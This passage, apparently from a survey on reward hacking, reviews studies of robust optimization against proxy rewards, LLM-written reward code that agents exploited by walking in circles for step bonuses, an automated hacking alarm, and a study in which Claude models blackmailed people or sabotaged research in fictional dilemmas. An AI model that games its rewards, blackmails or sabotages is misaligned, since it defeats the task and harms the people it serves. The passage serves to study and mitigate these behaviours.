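Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that the bound is a weak guarantee against the worst case. They calculate the worst true reward consistent with the correlation and train the agent against it. In the example with r = 0.8, P = 1 and χ² = 1, their formula raises the guaranteed gain from 0.5 to 0.8. With χ² = 4, it raises the gain only from −0.25 to −0.24. Across five environments, their agents had better worst-case returns than those of the earlier method. But they note that the correlation doesn't limit the true reward where the base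 policy never goes, so the reward there could be arbitrarily bad.

### Revising reward code written by language models

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* treats a faulty reward as a bug to diagnose. Claude Haiku wrote reward functions for small grid worlds in which an agent must, for example, fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. One function paid 0.02 for every forward step. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, an agent that kept moving forward could collect nearly 2 in bonuses, more than the goal is worth. The agent walked in circles and reached the goal in about 5% of episodes. Other reward functions got the environment wrong, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions.

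To catch such errors, the researchers trained an agent briefly on each function. Their program raised an alarm for reward hacking if the average reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20%. The language model then received the results and any warnings and revised its code, up to three times. These are the final success rates over ten runs:

| Task | No shaping | First draft | After revision | Written by people |
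|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Revision helped a lot in the first two tasks, but in the other two the agents did better without shaping. Much of the benefit seems to have come from a list of common mistakes in the revision prompt. When the model was given only the numerical results, it reached 68.6% in DoorKey and 11.5% in KeyCorridor. With the list but no specific warnings, it reached 87.6% and 70.7%.

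In a stricter test, the researchers included the list and a complete description of the environment in the prompt for the first draft. They tested three language models on two tasks. Revision raised the average success rate in five of the six combinations of model and task and lowered it in the other, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

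The alarm also gave false positives on simulated running tasks. These tasks have no definition of success, so the success rate was always zero while the reward was around 2,000. The program reported reward hacking every time, and the language model removed parts of the reward that were working. On one of these tasks, Hopper, agents with the revised rewards scored 525, while agents without shaping scored 882 after the same number of episodes.

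An agent that circles to collect step bonuses is exploiting the shaping, so potential-based shaping could also have fixed that case. The alarm worked there because the program could compare the shaped reward with a trustworthy success rate. The alarm would not catch the robot that brushes the switch, because that robot's recorded success rate is 100%.

### Do patches generalize?

Ideally, a patch for one exploit would also stop similar ones. *nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. When its owner forbids breaking white vases, the robot breaks a blue one. The post proposes treating such patches as training examples from which the robot should learn the general rule against breaking vases.

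In the comments, one reader argues that neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and that a rule about all vases is simpler than one about white vases. A reply points out that the simplest rule can be wrong. If people give rewards by pressing a button, the simplest explanation is that the button matters, and an agent that learns this will try to get the button pressed.

Evidence from large models suggests that training a model to behave well in close copies of the situations where it failed doesn't generalize well. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a test in which Anthropic's Claude models faced fictional dilemmas and sometimes blackmailed someone or sabotaged research. They generated similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant behaved well. Misbehavior on the test fell only from 22% to 15%, but it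 fell to about 3% when the training responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice.

Neither figure is good evidence of broader improvement, because the training cases resembled the test. In separate automated audits, training on such cases did not reduce misbehavior. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of patch risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. They still think direct training is sensible for narrow problems, such as a specific trick for getting around a model's safeguards.

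A less similar dataset, made up of conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked better. With only 3 million tokens of this data, the model did as well on the test as with about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and it did best in the audits. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

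These experiments mostly changed the examples a model learned from, not a reward function, so they are indirect evidence about reward patches. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would keep a model from learning to hack rewards in environments that encourage it. To prevent this, they write, developers also need to make the rewards consistent with the constitution.
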